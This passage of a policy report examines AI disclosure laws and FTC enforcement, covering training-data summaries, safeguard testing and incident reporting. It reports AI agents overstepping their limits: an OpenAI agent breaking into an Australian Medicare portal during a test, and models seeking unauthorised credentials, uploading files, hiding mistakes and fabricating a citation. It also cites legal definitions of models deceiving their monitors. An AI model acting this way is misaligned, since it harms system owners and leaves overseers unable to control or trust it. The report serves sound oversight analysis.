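OpenAI's statement gives substantive answers about the dates and the use of synthetic data, but Irwin's consumer could do little with the rest. Because one statement covers every system, it cannot help anyone choose between two of OpenAI's models, let alone compare OpenAI with a competitor.

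Other developers have followed the law's structure more closely. Goodwin describes Anthropic's statement as more structured than OpenAI's. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, gives each item a numbered heading in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), which makes omissions easier to see. Under "Sources and Owners of Datasets", it mentions "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" and again names no owner. Where it must explain the purpose of the data, it describes its mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence".

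The law is partly at fault. AB 2013 requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, and it has no provision on trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. This leaves companies unsure whether they have disclosed enough, and it lets reluctant ones disclose very little and claim to have complied. xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to overturn the law, partly on grounds of vagueness.

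The wording of H.R. 8094 is just as vague, since "sufficiently detailed" is no clearer than "high-level". But the FTC would have to write regulations before anyone had to comply. Article 53 of the AI Act also uses "sufficiently detailed", and the Commission used its template to make the meaning more exact. European practice is therefore the best available evidence of how an FTC form might work.

### What developers published in Europe

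OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains several facts missing from the company's California statement. The training data included more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI names its web crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it. It also names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a source, and lists three of the earlier models that generated synthetic data for Astra.

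OpenAI describes the domains it scraped only by category, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "region-specific portals". The nurse in the Tarnfield example would be no better off with this than she was with the category summary. A footnote in the Commission's notice plainly calls for a list of domain names, although OpenAI could point out that the same notice describes the item as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". The FTC could avoid this ambiguity by requiring developers to upload the domains as a data file.

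Some of the wording is also too vague to be false. OpenAI writes that Astra's training data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which would still be true if OpenAI had collected other data a week later. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters and matching against known files, so a reader cannot tell whether it used either on this model. An enforcer would struggle to prove such a statement false.

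Still, publishing a separate document for each model lets readers compare them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is worded almost identically to Astra's, but it puts the amount of video in a lower range, between 10,000 and a million hours. It also dates the crawled data from about 2018, while Astra's summary dates it from March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Neither document explains the change. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI obtained older material that someone else had crawled, and if so, it should disclose the source.

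*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades these documents using 242 measures based on the Commission's template. It grades a summary's transparency by whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and its usefulness by whether its intended readers can find it, understand it and act on it. An exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 2026.

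Their research group in Dublin now maintains a public list of grades, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. It had found 80 summaries when last checked and had graded 64 of them. A selection shows the pattern:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
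| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains many of the low marks. The lab reviewed the first 39 summaries in August and found none that named the specific websites the developer had crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not specify which edition. The archive changes over time, so the edition would show which pages they could have used. Google published one document for whole families of models. The researchers also struggled to find the summaries and sometimes reached them only by accident. H.R. 8094 would largely solve that problem with its central FTC website.

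These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Because the graders cannot inspect the data, a developer could earn a high mark with a detailed summary that left out an embarrassing dataset. The graders also read the template strictly, especially on domains, but even a more lenient grader would have trouble finding a single website in OpenAI's answer that an author could look up.

The results also bear on the objection that such summaries cost too much to prepare. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that if small open-source teams can produce good summaries, wealthy laboratories can too. They are right about the cost of filling in the form, but the best-graded teams tend to train on data they chose because it was open, so they have few trade secrets to protect and less reason to fear a lawsuit. Trade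 secrets and the fear of lawsuits probably explain the large developers' silence about domains better than the cost of compiling a list does.

The threat of penalties seems to have brought more summaries but not much more detail. The EU duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market in December 2025, but OpenAI's summary for it, marked version 1, is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. Astra's summary is dated the day before its release. Both summaries received the same grades, and the lab still lists 46 models without a summary that it thinks need one.

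Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding more information from leading developers on security and copyright compliance. If the Commission insists that developers disclose actual domain names, the FTC will have a tested approach to copy.

### What happens to a user's chats

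Disclosing how user data is handled raises fewer of these difficulties. A company can explain how long it keeps chats and whether it trains on them without showing competitors how to build its model or giving copyright plaintiffs a list of works. The explanation has to be exact, because collecting a chat, keeping it and training on it are separate acts. One developer might keep chats for 30 days to detect abuse and never train on them, while another might train on them within a week and then delete the originals.

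OpenAI's European summaries show how a badly framed question can mislead. One question in the template is whether the developer trained the model on users' interactions with that same model, and OpenAI ticked "no" for Astra. The next question is about the developer's other products and services. OpenAI ticked "yes" and explained that, subject to settings and opt-outs, it may train its models on what individuals do in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The first answer makes sense because the public had not yet used Astra, but someone who read only that answer could easily conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats.

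The European template also leaves out chats that a company keeps but doesn't train on, because Article 53 covers only training. EU data-protection law covers those chats. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its datasets contain personal information, which could come from a user's chat or from a stranger's web page about that user. Shen and colleagues point out that people can learn from disclosures at this level of detail that personal data is present, but cannot use them to verify anything themselves.

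H.R. 8094 is stronger on retention than either. Its inference clause would cover a company that keeps every conversation but trains on none of them. That matters more as people give AI agents access to their mailboxes and files, since an agent can collect far more than its user types. The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act might go as far, but WGMD's summary of it uses an ambiguous phrase, "what data their models collect". This most naturally means data from users, in which case the bill might not require any disclosure about training data, but it could also refer loosely to both.

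Even H.R. 8094 has a gap, because its definition of training data covers only the data on which a given model "was trained". A person who talks to Lark today cannot find her chat in Lark's summary, since Tarnfield finished training Lark before the chat took place. Tarnfield may train its next model on the chat, but by the time it publishes that model's summary, it will be too late for her to opt out. The FTC could close the gap by requiring developers to tell users, where they type, whether the conversation may be used to train future models, how long it will be kept and how to opt out.

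## Disclosing safeguards, misuse guardrails and uncontrolled behaviour

Disclosing safeguards raises few of the copyright problems that disclosing training data does. But a safeguard works most of the time, against some people, in some versions of a product, so a description that leaves out those conditions is of little use.

### What there is to disclose

Developers usually protect a model in several layers. The innermost is the model's training, in which the developer shows it examples of good refusals and rewards it for declining dangerous requests. This changes what the model tends to do but does not give it a fixed rule, so readers need to know how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. They need both rates because a model that refused to discuss drugs at all would score perfectly on dangerous questions about them but could not help a nurse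 with legitimate ones.

Filters are separate programs that check what a user types or what the model is about to answer. A developer may run a filter in its own app but not for companies that use the same model through an API, so a disclosure should state which products include the filter.

Monitoring follows accounts over time. One question about a toxic chemical is usually innocent, but forty in a week from a new account may not be. A developer could report how many accounts it suspended, how long it took to notice them and whether a person reviewed each case. Monitoring requires the developer to keep conversations for a while, so a developer that promises both quick deletion and close monitoring should explain how it will do both.

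Developers can also limit who gets a capability. The hypothetical company Tarnfield sells Wren, its model for finding software flaws, only to security firms. Since 60,000 people use Wren each month, Tarnfield's customers would want to know how it checks that a buyer is a security firm and how many applicants it has rejected.

Protections for minors combine age checks with changes to the product. The CHATBOT Act, a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Ted Cruz, would require family accounts for children under 13 and fix the most protective settings for teenagers without such an account. It would also require parental consent and ban targeted advertising to children, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*. A developer could disclose which of these measures it has, how it estimates a user's age and how often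 the estimate is wrong. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to tell it how their companion chatbots protect minors, as Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) reports.

The newest layer applies to agents, which act through a browser, a command line or a user's accounts. The developer decides what an agent may reach and how to enforce that limit. It can instruct the agent to stay off certain websites or run it on a network that has no connection to them. The phrase "restrictions on web access" could describe either method, but an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a network barrier works regardless, provided it has no holes.

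### From a promise to a measurement

Suppose that Lark, Tarnfield's messaging assistant, has a filter for questions about making weapons. Tarnfield could publish any of these statements:

- Lark has a filter for questions about weapons.
- Before release, our staff tested the filter with 1,000 questions about weapons.
- The filter stopped 970 of the 1,000 questions. All were in English, and we asked each one once, without disguising it. The filter also stopped 40 of 2,000 harmless questions about chemistry and history.

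A developer could truthfully say it has a filter even if the filter catches almost nothing. The sentence about testing adds who tested the filter and how much testing they did, but not whether the filter passed. Readers can judge the filter only from the measured result, and the test conditions matter as much as the figure.

If one in every 10,000 of Lark's 14 million monthly users asked one such question a month, a 97% success rate would still let through about 42 of the 1,400 questions. People who mean harm also try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97^20) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one question will probably stop a near copy of it, which lowers the figure, while a skilled person learns from each failure, which raises it. A test with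 single, undisguised questions in English cannot show which effect is larger.

More exact claims are also easier to disprove. The sentences below come from an invented system card for Lark. The last column shows what someone could do without access to Tarnfield's records.

| Sentence in the card | What it claims | Could an outsider prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| We trained Lark to refuse requests for help with violence. | A safeguard exists | No. A bad answer shows that the training failed, not that Tarnfield skipped it. |
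| We tested Lark extensively before release. | A test took place | No. "Extensively" has no fixed meaning, and the records are private. |
| Lark refused 97% of the requests in a named public benchmark, in English, with one attempt at each. | A measured result with its conditions | Yes, by repeating the test, if the same version of Lark is still available. |
| We suspend accounts that repeatedly seek help with crime. | A safeguard exists | Only by breaking Tarnfield's rules or with its permission. |
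| Nobody who gives an age under 13 can open an account without a parent's consent. | A safeguard exists and has no exceptions | Yes, by trying to open one. |
| Lark's agent opens only websites that its user has approved. | A safeguard exists and has no exceptions | Yes, with one recorded visit to another site, though the site's owner may not recognise the visitor. |

The sentences an outsider can disprove contain either a measurement or an absolute promise, and a cautious company will avoid both unless a rule requires them. In their letters of December 2025, ASTA's sponsors argued that safety disclosures enable third-party evaluators to assess a model's risks, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt. An evaluator could make good use of the benchmark sentence but would learn almost nothing from the one about extensive testing.

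### What the two federal bills would require

H.R. 8094 would have developers report how their models perform on public or industry-standard benchmarks. The report must include the precautions a model takes where there is a higher risk of inaccurate or harmful information. The bill names twelve subjects:

- health and medicine;
- biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- national security;
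- cybersecurity;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- elections;
- law enforcement;
- loans and housing;
- education;
- employment and hiring;
- public services;
- vulnerable groups, including minors and seniors.

The bill calls for developers to disclose how their safeguards perform under evaluation, not only whether they exist. But developers may run the evaluations themselves, and the bill does not require them to state how many attempts they made, in which languages, or with which filters switched on. The FTC could require these details in its regulations.

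It would also have to interpret the odd qualification that the precautions cover the twelve subjects "if such model responds to such questions". A developer whose model declines every question about elections might argue that it has nothing to report on them, although refusing is itself a precaution and can fail.

The list treats harm mainly as inaccurate or harmful information in a model's answers, but an agent that breaks into a server causes harm without giving anyone such information. The cybersecurity item clearly covers a user's question about hacking, but it covers hacking by the model itself only if read broadly.

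The bill also requires developers to describe their efforts to align the model with either NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a similar federally approved standard, "or" a model specification, which covers intended behaviour and guardrails. Because of the "or", a developer could write only about NIST and leave out the intended behaviour. The bill also refers to the specification "of any covered entity", which, read literally, could be a competitor's. Dean Ball's draft makes the specification a separate duty, which avoids the problem with "or".

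Finally, developers would have to provide "information on adverse incident monitoring and response procedures". A company could satisfy this by describing its reporting hotline and its review team, without disclosing anything they found. H.R. 8094 sets no deadline for reporting an incident to anyone.

ASTA's safeguard requirements, as WGMD summarises them, would, if read literally, let a company comply by listing the safeguards it has in place. The published accounts do not mention test results or incident deadlines, though ASTA's text may contain them. ASTA covers a wider range of subjects than H.R. 8094, since an agent that breaks into a server is operating dangerously under any interpretation.

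### Frameworks, release reports and incident reports

The state and European rules spread disclosure over several documents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things:

- how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, and what it does then;
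- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

Developers must publish the release report no later than they release the model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. The statute doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, so a developer could report a test result without the conditions others would need to repeat the test.

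All of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model that evades control. The definition does not cover a developer's protections for children or its measures against everyday fraud.

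Outsiders cannot always tell which developers must publish a framework, because private companies need not disclose the computing and revenue figures that determine whether the law covers them. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer under SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White call this difference a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

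The two states share a definition of a critical safety incident, and it is a narrow one. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

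The developer therefore does not have to report most dangerous behaviour until someone is hurt. The public does not see the reports, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. New York will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028.

In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for developers of the most powerful models. Companies may sign the Code or show another way that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories adopt a safety framework. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the processes and measures a company has or plans, as quoted in an annotated outline by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models.

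The signatory's release report is more demanding. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it describes the model and the company's risk assessment and mitigation, and the company must send it to the European Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity. A signatory has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and the longest deadline is 15 days. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must set out the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the company has corrected. California's reporting form requires only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement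 and a note of whether internal use was involved.

| | Safety framework | Release report | First incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | None | FTC sets the contents | None; procedures only |
| ASTA, as reported | Not mentioned | Update at each new model or substantial change | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 | Public; yearly review | Public, by the time of release | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
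| RAISE Act | Public; yearly review | Public, by the time of release | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU Code | Yes | To the AI Office before the model reaches the market | 2 to 15 days, by severity |

### When a model leaves its authorised scope

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that models concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, sought unauthorised credentials and uploaded files to the public internet. Models also communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep isolated. OpenAI called the effort voluntary, since no industry-wide disclosure standard exists.

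These incidents vary widely in seriousness. Chatbots have invented citations for years, and requiring developers to report every case would overwhelm the regulator. A model that tries to obtain credentials it isn't authorized to use is much more worrying, even if it fails. The state definitions would leave out nearly all such cases because nobody was hurt.

A better test would be whether the model left its authorised scope, meaning what its developer or user had allowed it to reach and do. Suppose Heron, the unreleased model that writes code for Tarnfield's engineers, is allowed to read one project's files and run that project's tests. Opening another team's password store would be outside its scope even if no damage followed, whereas writing a faulty function would be an ordinary error. Tarnfield would have to write down the scope before the run, because otherwise it could decide afterwards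 that Heron had been allowed to open the password store.

A useful report would give the task, the permitted scope, what the model did beyond that scope, whose systems it touched and which safeguards were switched on. It would also say how and when the developer found out, and how many runs the developer had examined. Six incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs but much less so in several billion, unless the developer had looked closely at only a few of them.

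Internal models need particular attention because a system card describes the product customers receive, and it could be accurate even while the company ran a version without the same safeguards internally. California and New York partly address this by requiring large frontier developers to send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change. Tarnfield would not have to send either state a summary about Heron, because its revenue of $300 million is too low. Even a large developer could leave out an intrusion that it did not consider relevant to catastrophic risk.

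### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

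The agent found a way to run instructions on the server without an account. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The non-public material it viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

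OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and announced an investigation.

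The table shows when each rule would have required a first report, had it applied. The dates are Australian and assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. If OpenAI knew earlier, each deadline would have come earlier.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| EU Code, shortest deadline | 2 days | 14 August | 27 |
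| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU Code, longest deadline | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| H.R. 8094 | None | Never | n/a |
| ASTA, as reported | None known | n/a | n/a |

OpenAI's own September framework would also have been faster. An adviser in the office of the minister responsible for Services Australia, citing news reports, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 20 or 28 August.

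Neither state law would have required a report. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, came nowhere near the threshold for catastrophic harm and, on the published evidence, did not involve deceiving OpenAI. The RAISE Act had also not yet taken effect. Whether the breach was serious enough to report under the EU Code is debatable. Senator Cantwell's framework comes closest to covering it because, according to MeriTalk, its reportable incidents also include those involving dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards.

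OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But California and New York both let a developer file a short report and amend it later, so an unfinished investigation need not delay the first notice. New York's deadline runs from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. California's runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished checking.

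None of these deadlines would have shortened the roughly 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give a company a reason not to look. To prevent this, the EU Code requires signatories to keep track of relevant information as they go. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that evidence of the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of the incident. OpenAI could review what happened in June because it had kept records of its agents' runs. A duty to keep such records and search them at fixed intervals would do more to reduce the delay in discovery than a shorter reporting deadline.

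A law that aims to limit damage should require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system as well as the regulator. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services under the RAISE Act. The New York office may pass reports to other government bodies but does not have to. Under either law, Services Australia, the only party that could repair the portal, might have heard nothing. The portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the flaw.

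That notice must also reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and at first rated the incident as low in impact. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. Albanese criticised OpenAI's choice of mailbox, but the government itself caused about nine days of the delay before its leaders heard. The RAISE Act requires every large developer to give the state three named contacts. Governments could publish equivalent contacts for developers that need to report a break-in.

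### AI's part in building new models

Incident reports document failures of control after they happen. DiMolfetta reports that ARI's October 2026 framework would also give the US government more insight into AI's role in development. The framework came as a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

The use of AI to develop AI belongs with uncontrolled behaviour because a system that helps build its successor could pass on mistakes that no person has checked. Anthropic said, according to Scripps News, that Claude was involved in some way in 90% of its research and development in September and "leads" 26% of it, meaning that the model takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. About 30,000 agents were working inside the company at any given time, and between 6% and 12% of its computing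 resources, depending on the task, went to safety monitoring.

Given these figures, a company asked for "AI's share of research" could truthfully answer either 90% or 26%, so a law would have to define its terms. ARI's proposal would be most useful if it set one measure for every developer and had them report separately how much of the AI's work a person had checked. A company could then report a high share of automated work without implying that nobody supervised it.

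There is a case for collecting the figures even if automated research is not yet dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think there is evidence of rapid progress toward full automation but are less sure how much it will speed up AI development or how severe the risks will be. They still want the government and the public to see more of this research now. If the risks prove severe, they favour setting thresholds beyond which companies would shift resources away from the riskiest research, and setting those thresholds requires data.

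However, a detailed breakdown could show competitors which parts of a laboratory's work its AI does best. That is a reason to keep the breakdown confidential, but a weak reason to withhold overall percentages, which Anthropic has already published voluntarily.

### What attackers could learn

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is stronger for some details than for others. Attackers gain little from learning that Lark has a weapons filter, or that it stopped 97% of test questions. A breakdown by subject and language is more sensitive, because it shows where the filter is weakest. The questions that got through, the exact behaviour that triggers an account review, and a map of the systems an agent can reach could help an attacker directly.

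The usual reply is tiered disclosure. Tarnfield would tell the public that the filter exists and publish the number, type and conditions of the tests, along with the overall result. The regulator would also receive a breakdown of the results and an account of the failures, and vetted testers would work with the system itself. The public could then hold Tarnfield to a specific claim without seeing the most sensitive evidence for it.

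For decades the US government has published the technical thresholds at which its export controls apply, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while classifying its methods of assessment. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes the same division for AI. Officials would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but objects to the White House's plan to keep its entire review framework secret, which would leave developers without published criteria for knowing where they stand.

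Her complaint points to the main weakness of tiered disclosure, which is that whoever controls the confidential tier can keep moving information into it. H.R. 8094 provides for both public and non-public information, but it lets developers redact what they send to the FTC. Tiered disclosure works only if at least one outside body sees the full version and can order a company to release anything it has hidden without good reason.

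Disclosure can also be tiered by time. If OpenAI had published the Medicare flaw in August, any hacker could have used it, because the portal was still online. That danger largely ended once the agency took the portal down. Yet the agency's information security chief told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. A victim with such a veto could keep an embarrassing breach secret indefinitely. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the owner at once and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, even if the owner objects. A disclosure law could set a similar limit for AI incidents, with earlier publication if the owner fixes the flaw sooner.

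## How the FTC would enforce a disclosure duty

The FTC can already act against a developer that lies about its model. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, which covers false system cards as well as false advertisements. But H.R. 8094 would change two limits on the agency's power. The FTC has trouble acting against a developer that stays silent, and it usually cannot fine a company for its first deception.

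### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. The agency must show that:

- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. It presumes that an express claim is material, since companies rarely advertise facts they think nobody cares about. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes it. Suppose that Tarnfield, the invented developer of the earlier sections, published a 97% refusal rate for its assistant Lark without running a test. That would be deceptive even if a later test gave 97%.

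Under the definition Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC can therefore bring an unfairness case against a company that never made any claim, but proving the injury and weighing it against the benefits is difficult. A model whose filter lets some harmful requests through may help a few criminals and several million students, and the FTC would have to argue that the harm from helping the criminals outweighs the benefit to the students. In a case like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, the agency might not be able to prove injury.

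### When silence is deceptive

An omission is deceptive when it turns a company's statement into a half-truth. If Tarnfield knows that Lark's filter for questions about weapons works only in English, but advertises that Lark blocks those questions without mentioning the limit, it misleads people who believe the claim.

The FTC would find it harder to act against a developer that says nothing at all about a risk. In 1984 it decided a case against International Harvester, a tractor maker that had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from the tank when a driver opened the cap, but had not adequately warned its customers. The commissioners concluded that pure silence about a risk was not deceptive, because buyers had no particular belief about the fuel cap that the company could exploit by saying nothing. They found the practice unfair instead, after weighing the burns against the modest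 cost of a warning. The FTC could also bring an unfairness case against a silent AI developer, but this approach works best once people have been hurt.

In the summer of 2026 the FTC proposed two policy statements that take a broader view of when silence is deceptive. The August proposal concerns prices that a business sets for each customer using personal data. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* explains that where consumers would reasonably expect prices not to depend on their data, a business should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. A vague phrase could itself mislead, and the FTC's example is a "specially selected" price.

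The July proposal applies similar reasoning to AI answers. Anthony DiResta, a consumer-protection lawyer, explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC thinks companies have marketed their systems as tools for producing the best possible output. Consumers therefore expect answers that aim at the truth, and a company may deceive them if it distorts those answers to serve an undisclosed purpose.

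The proposal would be hard to apply. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and that the FTC cannot tell deliberate steering from an ordinary mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the agency to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

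Both proposals depend on what consumers already believe. Shoppers mostly expect to pay the same price as everyone else, and people who use chatbots probably expect an honest answer. But hardly anyone has a belief about how many disguised questions a weapons filter can withstand, or whether a laboratory's unreleased agents can reach the internet. The FTC cannot use consumer expectations to impose a general duty to publish test results or incidents, so Congress would have to create one.

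### What H.R. 8094 adds

The FTC can write rules that define deceptive practices, but it normally has to follow a special procedure that Congress created in 1975. The agency must publish an early notice, show that the practice is widespread, hold hearings where interested parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and analyse the costs and benefits. The law professor Jeffrey Lubbers calculated in 2015 that rules made this way took more than five years on average, compared with less than one year for the FTC's ordinary rules.

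Congress added to the burden in 1980, after the agency tried to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post had mocked the plan as an attempt to turn the FTC into a "great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) uses that episode as a warning about the July proposal on AI accuracy.

H.R. 8094 would let the FTC write the disclosure rules through ordinary notice and comment. The agency would publish a draft, read the public's comments, and issue a final version with its reasons. Without this authority, the bill's one-year deadline would be nearly impossible to meet.

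The bill would also treat any breach of the resulting regulations as a trade-rule violation, so the FTC would no longer have to prove that a missing disclosure misled a reasonable consumer on a material point. It would have to prove only that the company was a covered entity and had not published what the regulations required.

The clause also makes civil penalties available. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, explains that the FTC cannot normally obtain them from an advertiser for a breach of Section 5 alone, but can if the advertiser breaks an FTC rule or an earlier consent order (a settlement with the force of an order). The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had already ruled the same practice deceptive in a contested case against someone else, but consent orders do not count as such rulings, and nearly all of the FTC's AI cases have ended in settlements.

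H.R. 8094 could penalize a developer for a first false statement about training data, which would normally bring no penalty under current law. Alston & Bird, another law firm, describes the bill as relying on existing enforcement powers and creating no new penalties. That is correct about the penalty amounts, but it could lead a developer to overlook this change.

The bill requires developers to publish information but never expressly forbids them to publish false information. A false account of where training data came from would probably breach the duty to describe it. But a false statement that the developer added voluntarily to the same page, such as a promise about future models, might not breach the bill. The FTC could then rely only on Section 5 and could not seek a penalty. The agency could fix this with one line in its regulations requiring everything on the page to be accurate.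 California's SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

H.R. 8094 extends the FTC's jurisdiction to nonprofits and telephone companies, but only for the new regulations. Section 5 would still normally not cover a false safety claim that a charity made outside its required disclosures. Banks and airlines would remain outside the FTC's jurisdiction. A bank whose own chatbot had 12 million users would therefore owe no disclosure under the bill, though an outside company that supplied the model would.

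The 14 days' notice before enforcement gives a company little protection. The FTC has to tell the company only that the law covers it, not what the breach is, although FedScoop describes the notice as one to companies in violation. The company also has no right to avoid liability by correcting the breach. If it fixed its page during the 14 days, it would stop the daily count of violations but still owe penalties for the earlier ones. A company might also argue that a demand for documents counts as "enforcement action", so the FTC would be wise to send the notice first.

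If the Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act lacks a clause on trade-rule violations like the one in H.R. 8094, a developer might pay nothing for its first breach.

### From a complaint to a case

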